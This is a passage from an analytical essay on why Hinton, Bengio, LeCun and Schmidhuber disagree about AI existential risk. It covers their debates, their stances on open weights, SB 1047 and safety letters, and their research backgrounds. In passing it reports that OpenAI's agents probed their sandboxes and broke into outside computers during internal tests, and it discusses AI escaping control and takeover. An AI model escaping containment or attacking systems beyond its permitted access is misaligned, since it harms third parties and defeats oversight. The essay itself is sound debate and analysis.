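Hinton and LeCun came closest to agreeing in August 2025, when Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. A mother is more intelligent than her baby but still looks after it, and Hinton hoped an AI could care for us in the same way. LeCun answered that this resembled the built-in guardrails he had been proposing for years.

They agree that safety should come from the machine's own motives, so that it doesn't depend entirely on a sandbox. After the 2026 attacks, that looks like a good idea. Hinton still holds this view, and told reporters in Las Vegas that people have to make AIs "care about us more than they care about themselves" (reported by Egan).

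But a caring mother doesn't obey her baby. She takes the scissors away even if it screams. LeCun wants machines that carry out the goals people give them, within limits, so people would still be in charge. If Hinton's idea worked perfectly, people would no longer control their future. They might live long and happy lives, which is much better than extinction, but the AI protecting them would overrule them whenever it thought best.

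Neither LeCun nor Hinton has shown how to build such a motive. Byrnes's objection to LeCun's design applies equally to Hinton's proposal, because a machine could learn a version of "caring" very different from a mother's. Bengio would rather start with an AI that has no goals, which avoids having to choose the right ones.

Hinton and LeCun also disagree about when the safety work must be done. Hinton says people might manage to make AI care about them "because we're still in control", so the work has to succeed before AI becomes much smarter than people. LeCun expects to keep adjusting the guardrails as the machines improve.

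## How have they debated one another, and which limits on AI has each backed?

LeCun debated Bengio on stage in June 2023 and argued with both Bengio and Hinton online that autumn. None of them appears to have changed position as a result. Since then, Hinton and Bengio have backed most of the major calls to restrict advanced AI, while LeCun isn't known to have backed any. Schmidhuber has stayed out of these debates, and his name is hard to find among either supporters or opponents of the calls.

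### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four researchers debated in Toronto whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat", the motion in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal before about 40 minutes of open debate.

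Tegmark put the existential risk from AI above 10%. LeCun said it was about as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. On those figures, they differed by a factor of at least ten million. Von Wendt (2023), who says he was heavily biased towards Bengio's side, reports these numbers in his summary of the debate, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

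Bengio gave a range of 10% to 50%, and von Wendt took it to be the chance of a catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that it was the chance of superhuman AI arriving and that it came from a workshop show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible and could be dangerous if people built it badly. He said they would build it to be docile, improve it step by step, and use better AI to stop anyone who misused it. Mitchell, his debate partner, rejected much more. She said that AI has no will of its own and that a superintelligence would be clever enough to understand what we really wanted. She also said that AI would be less capable than people for a long time, so LeCun was closer to Bengio than to her on timing.

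Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The final result was 64% for and 36% against. LeCun and Mitchell won because under the rules the side that gains support wins, although most voters still supported the motion.

The swing may not reflect any change of opinion. Suppose 1,000 people voted before the debate, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and nobody changed their mind. If 70% of those in favour and 80% of those against answered the email, the count would be 469 to 264, or 64% to 36%. A slightly higher response rate among LeCun's supporters could therefore explain the swing. Even a fully accurate vote would have shown only which side was more persuasive to people who had bought tickets.

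### How they talked past each other

In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes lists five ways the two sides talked past each other. One was that LeCun tended to count on people to solve the problem and then conclude that there wasn't one. Byrnes answered this with his example of the fire brigade.

They also kept arguing about when dangerous AI would arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it, but the motion didn't mention dates or LLMs. Byrnes points out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, everyone would call it an existential threat. He criticises his own side because Bengio nearly conceded that people should worry only if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away.

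All four speakers and the moderator drifted into arguing about policy. Someone can think a problem is serious and still dislike a proposed solution. Byrnes, for example, thinks alcoholism is a big problem but doesn't want Prohibition back. He also puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years above 10%, yet when others proposed banning large training runs, he was weakly against it.

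Mitchell said that talk of extinction was a dangerous distraction from present problems such as bias and misinformation. Byrnes replied that this assumes the risk is very small, which is the point under debate. On this view, a chance of extinction above 10% would deserve attention whatever else is going wrong, and the argument about distraction would be unnecessary if the chance were almost zero.

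His fifth complaint is that both sides used their arguments to convey a mood as well as to make a point. For example, calling a fear science fiction makes whoever holds it sound silly without showing that the fear is mistaken.

The wording of the motion caused some of this confusion. LeCun believed that AI could be very dangerous if engineers did their jobs badly, but that they would do them well. Someone with that view could vote either way, depending on whether they took "poses a threat" to refer to the danger before or after engineers have worked to make AI safe.

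### The argument moves online

That autumn LeCun used Facebook to call on the "silent majority" of AI scientists to speak up. He meant those who didn't believe in extinction scenarios, or who thought people could make AI safe and that open-source AI was the best way to do it.

Bengio replied that the issue was prudence, because nobody had given him a credible reason to think people would be safe with powerful AI that didn't share their aims. He agreed that people could influence what happened, but said they were investing 50 to 100 times as much in making AI more capable as in safety and governance. He said he had supported open source all his adult life, but that giving everyone very powerful AI would be like letting everyone own a machine gun.

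Hinton and Bengio had also just joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, VentureBeat reported. Safety was getting only 1% to 2%, according to Bengio. A later version of the proposal appeared in *Science* in May 2024. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) quotes a co-author of the proposal complaining that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies.

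At the end of October, the argument spread to X. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, had told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some of AI's risks in order to bring in strict rules and shut out competitors. Hinton replied that he didn't fit this theory, because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

LeCun then told Hinton in a post that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their businesses by banning open research, open-source code and open models. Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) quotes the post. LeCun was harsher about the heads of AI companies, accusing them of fear-mongering. If they succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI", and he called that a catastrophe too. He said some of them were probably sincere,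 but had an "unwarranted superiority complex" that made them trust only themselves with AI.

Bengio answered on 2 November. "He doesn't know — nobody knows," he told Business Insider, and he called it dangerous to deny the risk without strong evidence. He said he and LeCun agreed that human-level AI might be a few years to a few decades away. He also agreed that it would be bad for a few companies to control AI, and ranked the concentration of power as the second most important problem after existential risk. He wanted governments to listen to independent experts, not only to the companies.

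LeCun's point about who benefits doesn't show that the danger is small, because a true warning can also be good for business. Bengio's reply that "nobody knows" doesn't establish how large the risk is either, since it is compatible with a risk of 20% or of one in a million. Their underlying disagreement was about the burden of proof. Bengio wants developers to show that AI is safe before they go ahead, whereas LeCun wants evidence of danger before anyone restricts them.

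### Releasing the weights

Much of this argument was about open weights. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's weights on computers it controls, so people can only send the model questions. Meta released open weights for its Llama models while LeCun worked there, which lets anyone download the models, run them and change them.

LeCun thinks wide access makes AI safer and fairer. Researchers can inspect and test an open model without the developer's permission, and other people can fix faults or adapt it to their own language. He told Lex Fridman that people will soon get most of their information through AI, so a handful of companies shouldn't control that information. Schmidhuber also supports open-source AI and expects it to compete with commercial AI.

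The main objection is that nobody can take a release back. If OpenAI discovers that ChatGPT will help someone attack a power station, it can change the model for all its users that day. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. People can also train an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which costs far less than building a new model. Hinton has compared releasing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, the American electronics chain.

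LeCun was still arguing about open models in November 2026. He replied to a video of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, telling the US Congress in 2023 that developers can't monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public. LeCun wrote that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal", and compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning Arabic printing. Anthropic says it never sought a ban, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026).

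LeCun had used the printing press as a comparison before. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reports that in June the US blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos 5, and that LeCun called this a medieval practice. Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights, so LeCun evidently objects to limits on who may use AI as well as on who may copy it.

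Printing has made the world much better off, even though books can't be recalled. Openly released models can't be recalled either, but unlike books, AI agents can break into computers by themselves, as OpenAI's did in July. Keeping a model closed for a year is also a practical precaution, because the company can still release it afterwards.

LeCun makes the good point in reply that a monopoly may be just as hard to undo. If one company or government gained sole control of a very powerful AI, others might never be able to take that control away. LeCun's case for openness seems stronger for models that can do only limited harm, but Bengio's case against it seems much stronger for a model that could help a few people kill millions, because a single misuse could outweigh all the benefits of access.

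An obvious compromise is to test each model and release only those that pass, but somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and LeCun doesn't want his competitors to end up with that power.

### California's safety bill

In 2024 California tried to regulate large AI models through Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It required developers to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors, report serious incidents and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. The bill was meant to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage.

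Hinton and Bengio supported the bill in a joint letter with Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. LeCun opposed it. He said governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the basic technology, and that companies would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

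The bill didn't ban open weights, and its shutdown rule applied only to copies under the developer's control. LeCun still had some reason to worry, because developers had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, which is harder to show when anyone can remove their safeguards. Whether that difficulty is a fault in the bill or its purpose depends on how dangerous you think the models are.

### The letters they signed

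In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised the first big letter of this period. It called for a six-month pause, but AI companies carried on training their models. Bengio signed the letter, while Hinton, who was still at Google, didn't. LeCun said on Twitter that he hadn't signed it and disagreed with its premise.

The extinction statement two months later attracted far more signatories from industry, perhaps because it didn't ask them to do anything. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but says no leaders from Meta signed. However, *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists LeCun among those who agreed to the Asilomar principles of 2017, which included planning for existential risks.

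A later letter, from 2023, went further and called for an international AI treaty. Bengio was among its best-known signatories, according to Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*. *Urging an International AI Treaty* lists the letter's proposals: a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any one model, a commission to check that countries comply, and a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

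The cap would fall over time because training methods keep improving. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halved each year, developers would need only one-eighth as much after three years. A fixed cap would therefore allow increasingly capable models.

In September 2025 Hinton joined more than 200 politicians, Nobel laureates and experts in asking governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (Semafor, *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*, 2025). Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline.

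The next month, Hinton and Bengio both signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported more than 1,500 signatories at the time. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), 64% of 2,000 American adults polled for the institute thought work on superhuman AI should stop until proven safe, or stop for good. The consensus condition could keep the ban in place for a very long time, because LeCun already thinks people will build such machines safely, while Hinton and Bengio would need strong evidence before they agreed.

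The October 2026 letter on containment is narrower and more practical. It covers AI that can carry out cyberattacks. Scientists from 34 countries signed it, asking developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight. An international body would set the standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually be public. The signatories said voluntary promises weren't enough. A month earlier, six companies had signed a White House accord with no formal means of enforcement.

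LeCun didn't sign the letter. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports his view that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures. But the signatories are asking for better engineering, and his own complaints about leaky sandboxes seem like a good reason to set containment standards. He may object to an international body enforcing them, or to being associated with the other signatories.

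| | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun | Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause letter, March 2023** | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign; disagreed with its premise | No record found |
| **Extinction statement, May 2023** | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | No record found |
| **California's SB 1047, 2024** | Backed | Backed | Opposed | No record found |
| **Superintelligence statement, October 2025** | Signed | Signed | No record found | No record found |
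| **Containment letter, October 2026** | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | No record found |

The gaps for Schmidhuber fit his view that nobody can stop AI, since someone who believes that has little reason to ask for a pause. But they don't prove that he refused to sign anything.

### Bengio at the Security Council

Three weeks before the containment letter, Bengio took a broader set of demands to the UN Security Council. France had called the meeting, and Bengio, co-chair of the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, opened it, according to Dakota Free Press' *Computer Scientists to Security Council* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives of three AI companies also addressed the Council, amid warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control.

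In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for licences for the most advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance, and a shared system for reporting incidents. Developers would also have to show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to deploy.

That last demand goes further than Hinton's proposal for approval before sale. The July attack shows why Bengio might want more. OpenAI's agents did their damage during internal tests, so approval required only before release would have come too late. But LeCun's question about making a turbojet safe in 1930 applies here, because it is hard to prove anything about a model that doesn't exist yet. Experts could at least inspect its training plans and the sandbox where developers will test it.

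Insurance would help with smaller accidents. An insurer that had to pay for damage to companies like Hugging Face would probably charge OpenAI higher premiums until it fixed its sandboxes. Insurance wouldn't help much with extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one.

Bengio also told the Council not to accept that companies are trapped in a race. They say they would slow down if they could, he said, and "They can." He immediately added that nobody should count on them to do so. He accused them of taking reckless risks out of self-interest. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that he is serving the companies' interests, even inadvertently.

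The US rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). This disagreement is a much bigger obstacle to a treaty than anything LeCun has said.

### LeCun against a slowdown

By the time of the Security Council meeting, some company leaders were asking for a slowdown themselves. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes the most detailed plan, Amodei's. Under it, outside evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops to observe safety work from the inside, and governments would help rival companies coordinate. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported "pacing" AI development, which he said didn't mean stopping it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

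In Seoul in October, LeCun spoke out against slowing down AI development. He doesn't seem to have published a separate case against a treaty, though most of his reasons would also apply to a treaty. He expects safety to come from building better systems, so in his view a delay would also put off some of the work that makes AI safe.

He also told Forlini that Amodei and Altman do great harm by saying that AI could kill everyone. He said such talk terrifies the public and is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that company leaders spread fear to gain control of AI. Both could be true if the fear puts off customers but wins over regulators, though that would be a risky strategy for a company.

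### Did any of them change his mind?

None of the four is known to have changed position because of a debate. A week before he faced Bengio in the Munk Debate in Toronto, LeCun called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", Taylor reported, and he was no more worried in October 2026. Hinton and Bengio had already changed their minds before the debate.

The closest thing to an exception is Hinton, who lowers his public estimate of the risk to allow for other people's opinions, though their disagreement hasn't changed how he sees the argument.

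A commenter under von Wendt's post moved towards Bengio after the Munk Debate, although the vote shifted the other way. The commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but they had said nothing the commenter didn't already know and agree with, which was the main reason for the shift.

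## Do their research programmes explain the split?

Their research programmes only partly explain the split. Each man's research has clearly shaped how he argues about risk, but it is a poor predictor of how worried he is. Hinton and Bengio did much the same kind of work for decades without being alarmed, and Bengio and LeCun made very similar criticisms of LLMs before drawing opposite conclusions about the danger.

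### An explanation for each man

Hinton spent his career comparing brains with machines, so he was well placed to notice when machines surpassed brains. This may explain his alarm, which by his own account came from such a comparison.

Bengio works on uncertainty. Someone used to keeping unlikely explanations under consideration might also take unlikely disasters seriously. If this is true of Bengio, his worry should depend more on how bad the outcome would be than on confidence that it will happen. This fits his 2023 FAQ, where he argues that even a small probability of catastrophe matters.

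LeCun built systems that companies sold and used, so his work should lead him to see safety as ordinary engineering, in which people test a machine, find its faults and fix them. Schmidhuber has worked on self-improving machines since 1987, so he should have taken superintelligence for granted long before ChatGPT and not been shaken by it.

All four predictions are roughly right, but they are mostly about how each man thinks. To explain the split, they must also account for why two of the men are afraid and two aren't. The explanation is weakest for Schmidhuber. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Muehlhauser used to run, also took self-improving AI seriously, and its researchers concluded that it might kill everyone. Schmidhuber takes superhuman AI for granted, but so does LeCun (2024), who wrote of its arrival in slides for a Harvard talk that "we should welcome that not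 fear it".

### Reading cheques at Bell Labs

The best evidence about LeCun's engineering is the cheque reader he built at Bell Labs. Banks were paying people to read the amounts on cheques, and an automatic reader would save money if it could read half of them and misread no more than about 1%. In *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio describe a version that just met this standard, reading 50% of cheques correctly, misreading 1% and passing the other 49% to people.

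The system looked for places where the amount might be and cut the handwriting into possible characters in many different ways. A convolutional network then scored each character, and a set of rules threw out anything that couldn't be an amount of money. Each remaining reading had a penalty, which was lower for a better fit, and the system chose the reading with the lowest one. In simplified form, its confidence in that choice was

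confidence = e^(−penalty of the best reading) ÷ sum of e^(−penalty) over all readings

Suppose a cheque has three possible readings, $100, $700 and $180, with penalties of 1, 2 and 4. The system chooses $100, but with only 71% confidence, so a sensible bank would have someone look at the cheque. If the penalties for $700 and $180 were 6 and 8 instead, its confidence would be 99%.

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reports a test of a later version on 646 machine-printed business cheques. That version read 82% correctly and rejected 17%, while the previous system had read 68% correctly and rejected 31%. Both misread 1%, so the improvement saved people work but didn't reduce mistakes.

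This is close to how LeCun now talks about AI safety. The network didn't have to be perfect, because the designers chose an acceptable error rate and left the hard cases to people. A 1% error rate on a million cheques means 10,000 mistakes, but customers complain and the bank corrects them. The method depends on mistakes being small and reversible.

However, Bengio co-authored both papers. If building a cheque reader made people calm about AI, it should have had some effect on him too. The system also calculated uncertainty to determine when to refer a cheque to a person, and uncertainty is supposed to be Bengio's subject. LeCun spent much longer than Bengio in industrial laboratories, so deployment may still have influenced him more, but their shared project could help explain either man's view.

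### "Machine learning has become alchemy"

A dispute in 2017 shows LeCun's attitude to theory more clearly. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht had won the Test of Time award at NIPS (now NeurIPS). Synced (2017) reports that Rahimi said in his speech that machine learning had "become alchemy". Alchemists had made useful discoveries, and Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that Rahimi meant researchers were relying more and more on tricks that worked well but that they barely understood.

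In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called this insulting and wrong. He said that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them. People built steam engines before they had thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before they understood aerodynamics. He compared criticising engineers for working without a theory to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being one of the physicists who later explained it.

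He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because it had once led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. Training adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its error, and it can get stuck where the error is still high but no small step reduces it. Nobody could prove that training would avoid this, although in practice it usually did. Other methods had no such sticking points, so researchers could prove that they would reach the lowest possible error, and many switched to them. LeCun compared these researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

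In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what people like LeCun knew by intuition. He didn't think the problem was a lack of theory, and he agreed that alchemical methods were important. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) added that by "rigor" they mostly meant better experiments, and that they weren't asking anyone to slow down. They had found cases where just changing the order in which a computer added numbers could make training produce a very different result.

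So LeCun was arguing against a stronger demand than the one Rahimi had made. The following year he still worried that too much work on understanding would slow innovation. "It's not alchemy, it's engineering," he said in a press report that Awesome Capital (2018) reproduces. "Engineering is messy."

### Does the same attitude shape his view of risk?

LeCun's research background probably does explain his position. In the 2019 Facebook debate, he saw little point in arguing about dangerous machines that nobody had begun to design, and in 2023 he compared the safety question to asking about turbojets in 1930. His 2022 paper allows for "cost terms that implement safety guardrails" but doesn't specify them, as *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out. In each case, he expects people to build the machine first and work out the details later. He had watched his field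 lose a decade because people wanted guarantees, so he was very likely suspicious when safety researchers asked for them.

But being right about how to make progress doesn't mean he is right about how to avoid a catastrophe. Researchers who gave up on neural networks lost time but could go back to them, whereas extinction is irreversible. Rahimi thought the standard should depend on the stakes. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing that alchemy is fine for "photo-sharing services", but he thought AI had become too important to society for such slapdash methods.

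LeCun's examples also leave out inventions that have to withstand an opponent. The Windows on Theory post is by a cryptography teacher who often compares the field's early history to alchemy. Early cryptography is a better comparison for AI risk than the steam engine. People considered the Vigenère cipher unbreakable for about three centuries, until a Prussian officer published a general way to break it in 1863. It had worked well for people who weren't facing a good codebreaker. OpenAI's agents looked for weaknesses in their sandboxes, much as a codebreaker does with a cipher, whereas a steam engine doesn't look for weaknesses in its safety valve.

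A preference for building over theory also can't explain why LeCun is calmer than Hinton, because Hinton shares it. "I don't do theory and my math isn't good enough," he told a panel in autumn 2023, transcribed in MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded much like LeCun on the same panel. He called AI an engineering science, in which "you have to build the artifact first" before you can take it apart and understand it. But he had signed the extinction statement that May, and he told the panel that understanding these systems was urgent and that he wanted about a hundred times more research on what goes on inside them.

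### Decades without alarm

Hinton's research programme can't by itself explain why he changed his mind when he did, because by 2023 he had been comparing brains and machines for about 50 years. For nearly all that time the comparison reassured him, because he thought brains were better. TIME dates his change of mind to February 2023, when he realised that digital intelligence "may be better than the brain already".

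Hinton's change of mind came out of his work on mortal computation, which he had begun publishing only months earlier. His research therefore contributed to his alarm, but through a recent project that overturned the main assumption of his previous five decades of work. In 2021, someone predicting his views from his career would probably have expected him to be calm about AI risk.

When people say that brains learn from far fewer examples than neural networks, Hinton told the panel, they are usually comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that knows nothing. He said the difference is much smaller if the undergraduate and a trained LLM are given a new task, because both can draw on what they already know. That is a fair correction, though the LLM needed vastly more text than the student to get to that point. Hinton had long compared brains with neural networks, and after he changed his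 mind, he drew new arguments for his new view from that comparison.

Bengio's timing fits the explanation even less well. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he began research in 1986 and for most of his career didn't think about how people might misuse his discoveries. When he read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of AI, he understood the argument intellectually, but he still thought that AI research was on a good path overall and that existential risk would matter only in the distant future. He was already an expert on uncertainty, and Russell had described a disaster with an uncertain probability. If working on uncertainty makes people worry about such things, he should have started worrying then.

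Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures, and he found some. He was impressed within a month or two, but he still thought it was weak at deliberate reasoning. He had spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks, based on GFlowNets, that might fix this weakness, and he realised that human-level AI could therefore be much closer than he had assumed.

This is the best evidence that Bengio's research made him worry, though not for the reason people usually give. The prospect of success alarmed him, and he had already been working on uncertainty before then.

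Their research careers might have made Hinton and Bengio prone to alarm years before ChatGPT triggered it. The evidence on timing can't rule this out. But the research explanation then needs some way to identify who was prone to alarm before the trigger, or it can fit any outcome.

### The same criticism of language models

Bengio and LeCun are the best pair to compare because their research was so similar. In 2021 they and Hinton wrote that current deep learning had fundamental weaknesses that bigger networks alone wouldn't overcome. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu then argued, much as LeCun might have, that making LLMs bigger was unlikely to make them reliable. They also noted that larger models did worse on some well-defined tasks.

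They blamed this partly on a single network doing two different jobs. A world model should be compact, and one for Go, for example, needs to contain only a few simple rules. But the part that uses those rules to find good moves has to be very large, because a few rules allow an enormous number of games. Bengio and Hu wanted to separate the two parts, as Scientist AI later did. LeCun also wants a separate world model, and JEPA is meant to provide it.

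Yet the next post on Bengio's blog argued for slowing AI development, which LeCun opposed. The two agreed about what LLMs were missing, and each was working on a way to supply it. They also gave similar dates in 2023. So the belief that LLMs lack something important can't be what separates worried researchers from calm ones. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that AI has moved from an "age of scaling" back to an "age of research", and he left OpenAI to start a company called Safe Superintelligence.

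Bengio and Hu, however, put much more weight on uncertainty than LeCun did. They warned that a system relying on one world model could be confidently wrong and make unsafe decisions, so they wanted it to consider many. LeCun's 2022 design relies on a single world model that adjusts to each task. This difference in their research might have contributed to their disagreement about existential risk.

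But thinking in probabilities doesn't determine how cautious to be. Bengio's post on the psychology of AI researchers gives an example from 1939. The physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and that caution meant playing it down. His colleague Leo Szilard thought caution meant assuming it would happen and preparing. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on the probability. Bengio sides with Szilard on how to act, and that choice doesn't follow from the mathematics he works on.

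Bengio also uses his own field to explain why experts disagree. Two models that fit the same data well can make very different predictions where data is scarce, and nobody has data on machines smarter than people. He recommends considering every view that fits the facts, including views you dislike. For him, that means giving LeCun's optimism some weight, which should make him less worried than he would otherwise be, although respecting uncertainty can also increase alarm.

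### How easily four cases fit

With only four people, it is easy to find a trait that seems to explain the split. If a coin toss decided whether each man had a trait, there would be 16 equally likely results. In one, only Hinton and Bengio would have it, and in another, only LeCun and Schmidhuber would. Either result would seem to explain the split, so a trait assigned at random has a 1 in 8 chance of matching it.

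If you try ten independent traits, the chance that at least one matches is

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%

With 20 traits, the chance that at least one matches the split by coincidence is 93%. A biographer could easily think of 20 to check, such as whether each man worked in industry, studied the brain, liked theory or supervised many students.

Real traits don't behave like coin tosses. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have so much in common that many traits would include all three and leave out Schmidhuber, which makes matches rarer. But a biographer can choose how to define each trait after seeing who is worried, which makes matches more common. For example, "built systems that people used" fits LeCun, but Schmidhuber's LSTMs also ran in commercial products, and Hinton spent ten years at Google. The calculation is only a warning, but matches are easy to find. Even alphabetical order is a match, since Bengio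 and Hinton, who are worried, come before LeCun and Schmidhuber, who aren't.

The research explanation is even more flexible than a single trait, because it uses a different one for each man. Each could also have explained the opposite view:

| | Research | Why it might explain his view | Why it might explain the opposite view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hinton** | Comparing brains with machines | He noticed where machines are better | He knows how much brains can do that machines can't |
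| **Bengio** | Uncertainty | He takes unlikely disasters seriously | He distrusts confident stories about the future |
| **LeCun** | Systems that people use | He has seen engineers fix faults | He has seen how often systems fail |
| **Schmidhuber** | Self-improving machines | He got used to the idea of superintelligence long ago | He knows how quickly such machines might leave us behind |

If LeCun had become the one warning about extinction, his years of watching systems fail would seem like a good explanation for that view. A fairer test would define one trait clearly in advance and check it against the views of several hundred researchers.

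### What their research does explain

Their research is much better at explaining what kind of argument each man makes. A reader could probably match most of their arguments about risk to the right man without seeing the names. Hinton counts connections and compares how fast brains and digital copies can share what they learn. Bengio averages over explanations and asks how likely each one is. LeCun talks about brakes, jet engines and terms in a cost function. Schmidhuber expects machines to be curious and to improve themselves. He has been trying to make machines curious since 1990, and he designed his Gödel machine to improve itself.

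Their research programmes also help to explain the remedies Bengio and LeCun propose. Bengio wants to make AI safe with a system that estimates probabilities, and LeCun with a world model and built-in objectives. Each had been working on the main parts of his solution before he offered it as an answer to existential risk. People naturally look for answers in the field they know best, so this doesn't make either solution wrong, but it is a reason to want criticism from researchers who work on something else.

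Their methods don't determine the probabilities and penalties that go into them. Bengio's method of averaging over explanations would work just as well for someone who thought the chance of a takeover was one in a million, and LeCun could put an enormous penalty on any plan that might cause people to lose control.

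## Do employers, money or personal motives explain the split?

Employers and money explain little of the split. Hinton spoke more freely after he left Google, but LeCun was no more worried after he left Meta, and Bengio became alarmed while still in the university job he had held for 30 years. Personal motives are harder to rule out, because it is easy to think of one for either side.

### Who has paid them

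Hinton was a professor in Toronto for about three decades before he became rich from neural networks. After winning the image recognition contest in 2012, Hinton, then 65, and his two students formed a company and sold it to Google for $44 million. Rothman reports that Hinton bought an island in Ontario's Georgian Bay after the sale. He then worked part-time for Google. According to Google's Peter Norvig, quoted in MIT Technology Review, the company had asked Hinton if he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's".

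LeCun joined Facebook in 2013 and kept his professorship in New York. He ran the company's research laboratory, FAIR, for five years and was chief AI scientist for seven, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*.

Bengio stayed at a public university, but in 2016 he co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI for other businesses. The American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy it in 2020. Schmidhuber's institutes in Switzerland and Saudi Arabia rely heavily on public money. He also co-founded NNAISENSE, a company in Lugano that applies neural networks to industry, and now advises Sakana AI.

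None of the four needed a particular opinion about extinction to earn a living, but each had something to gain or lose from the one he holds:

| | What his view could gain him | What it could cost him |
|---|---|---|
| **Hinton** | Attention, and a reputation as the inventor who spoke out | Pride in his life's work |
| **Bengio** | Influence with governments, and money for LawZero | The belief that his earlier research did only good |
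| **LeCun** | Lighter regulation, and the freedom to build what he wants | His reputation, if there is a disaster |
| **Schmidhuber** | More interest in self-improving AI, and in his claim to have started it | Blame, if such machines prove dangerous |

### Hinton after Google

Two of the men left large companies, so we can check whether their opinions changed after they left. In March 2023, while still at Google, Hinton told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. In May, just after leaving, he put the chance at 50%. He hadn't signed the March letter asking for a pause, but he signed the extinction statement at the end of May. This is what you would expect if Google had been holding him back, and he has said that he censored himself there.

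But Hinton was changing his mind during the same few months, so he might have sounded more worried by May even if he had stayed at Google. He also thought a pause was impossible, which would have been a reason not to sign the March letter wherever he worked. Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement while he ran Google DeepMind, and Hinton had been gloomy in front of a reporter in 2015, two years after he joined Google. Working there probably affected how much Hinton said in public, but there is little sign that it affected what he believed.

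### LeCun after Meta

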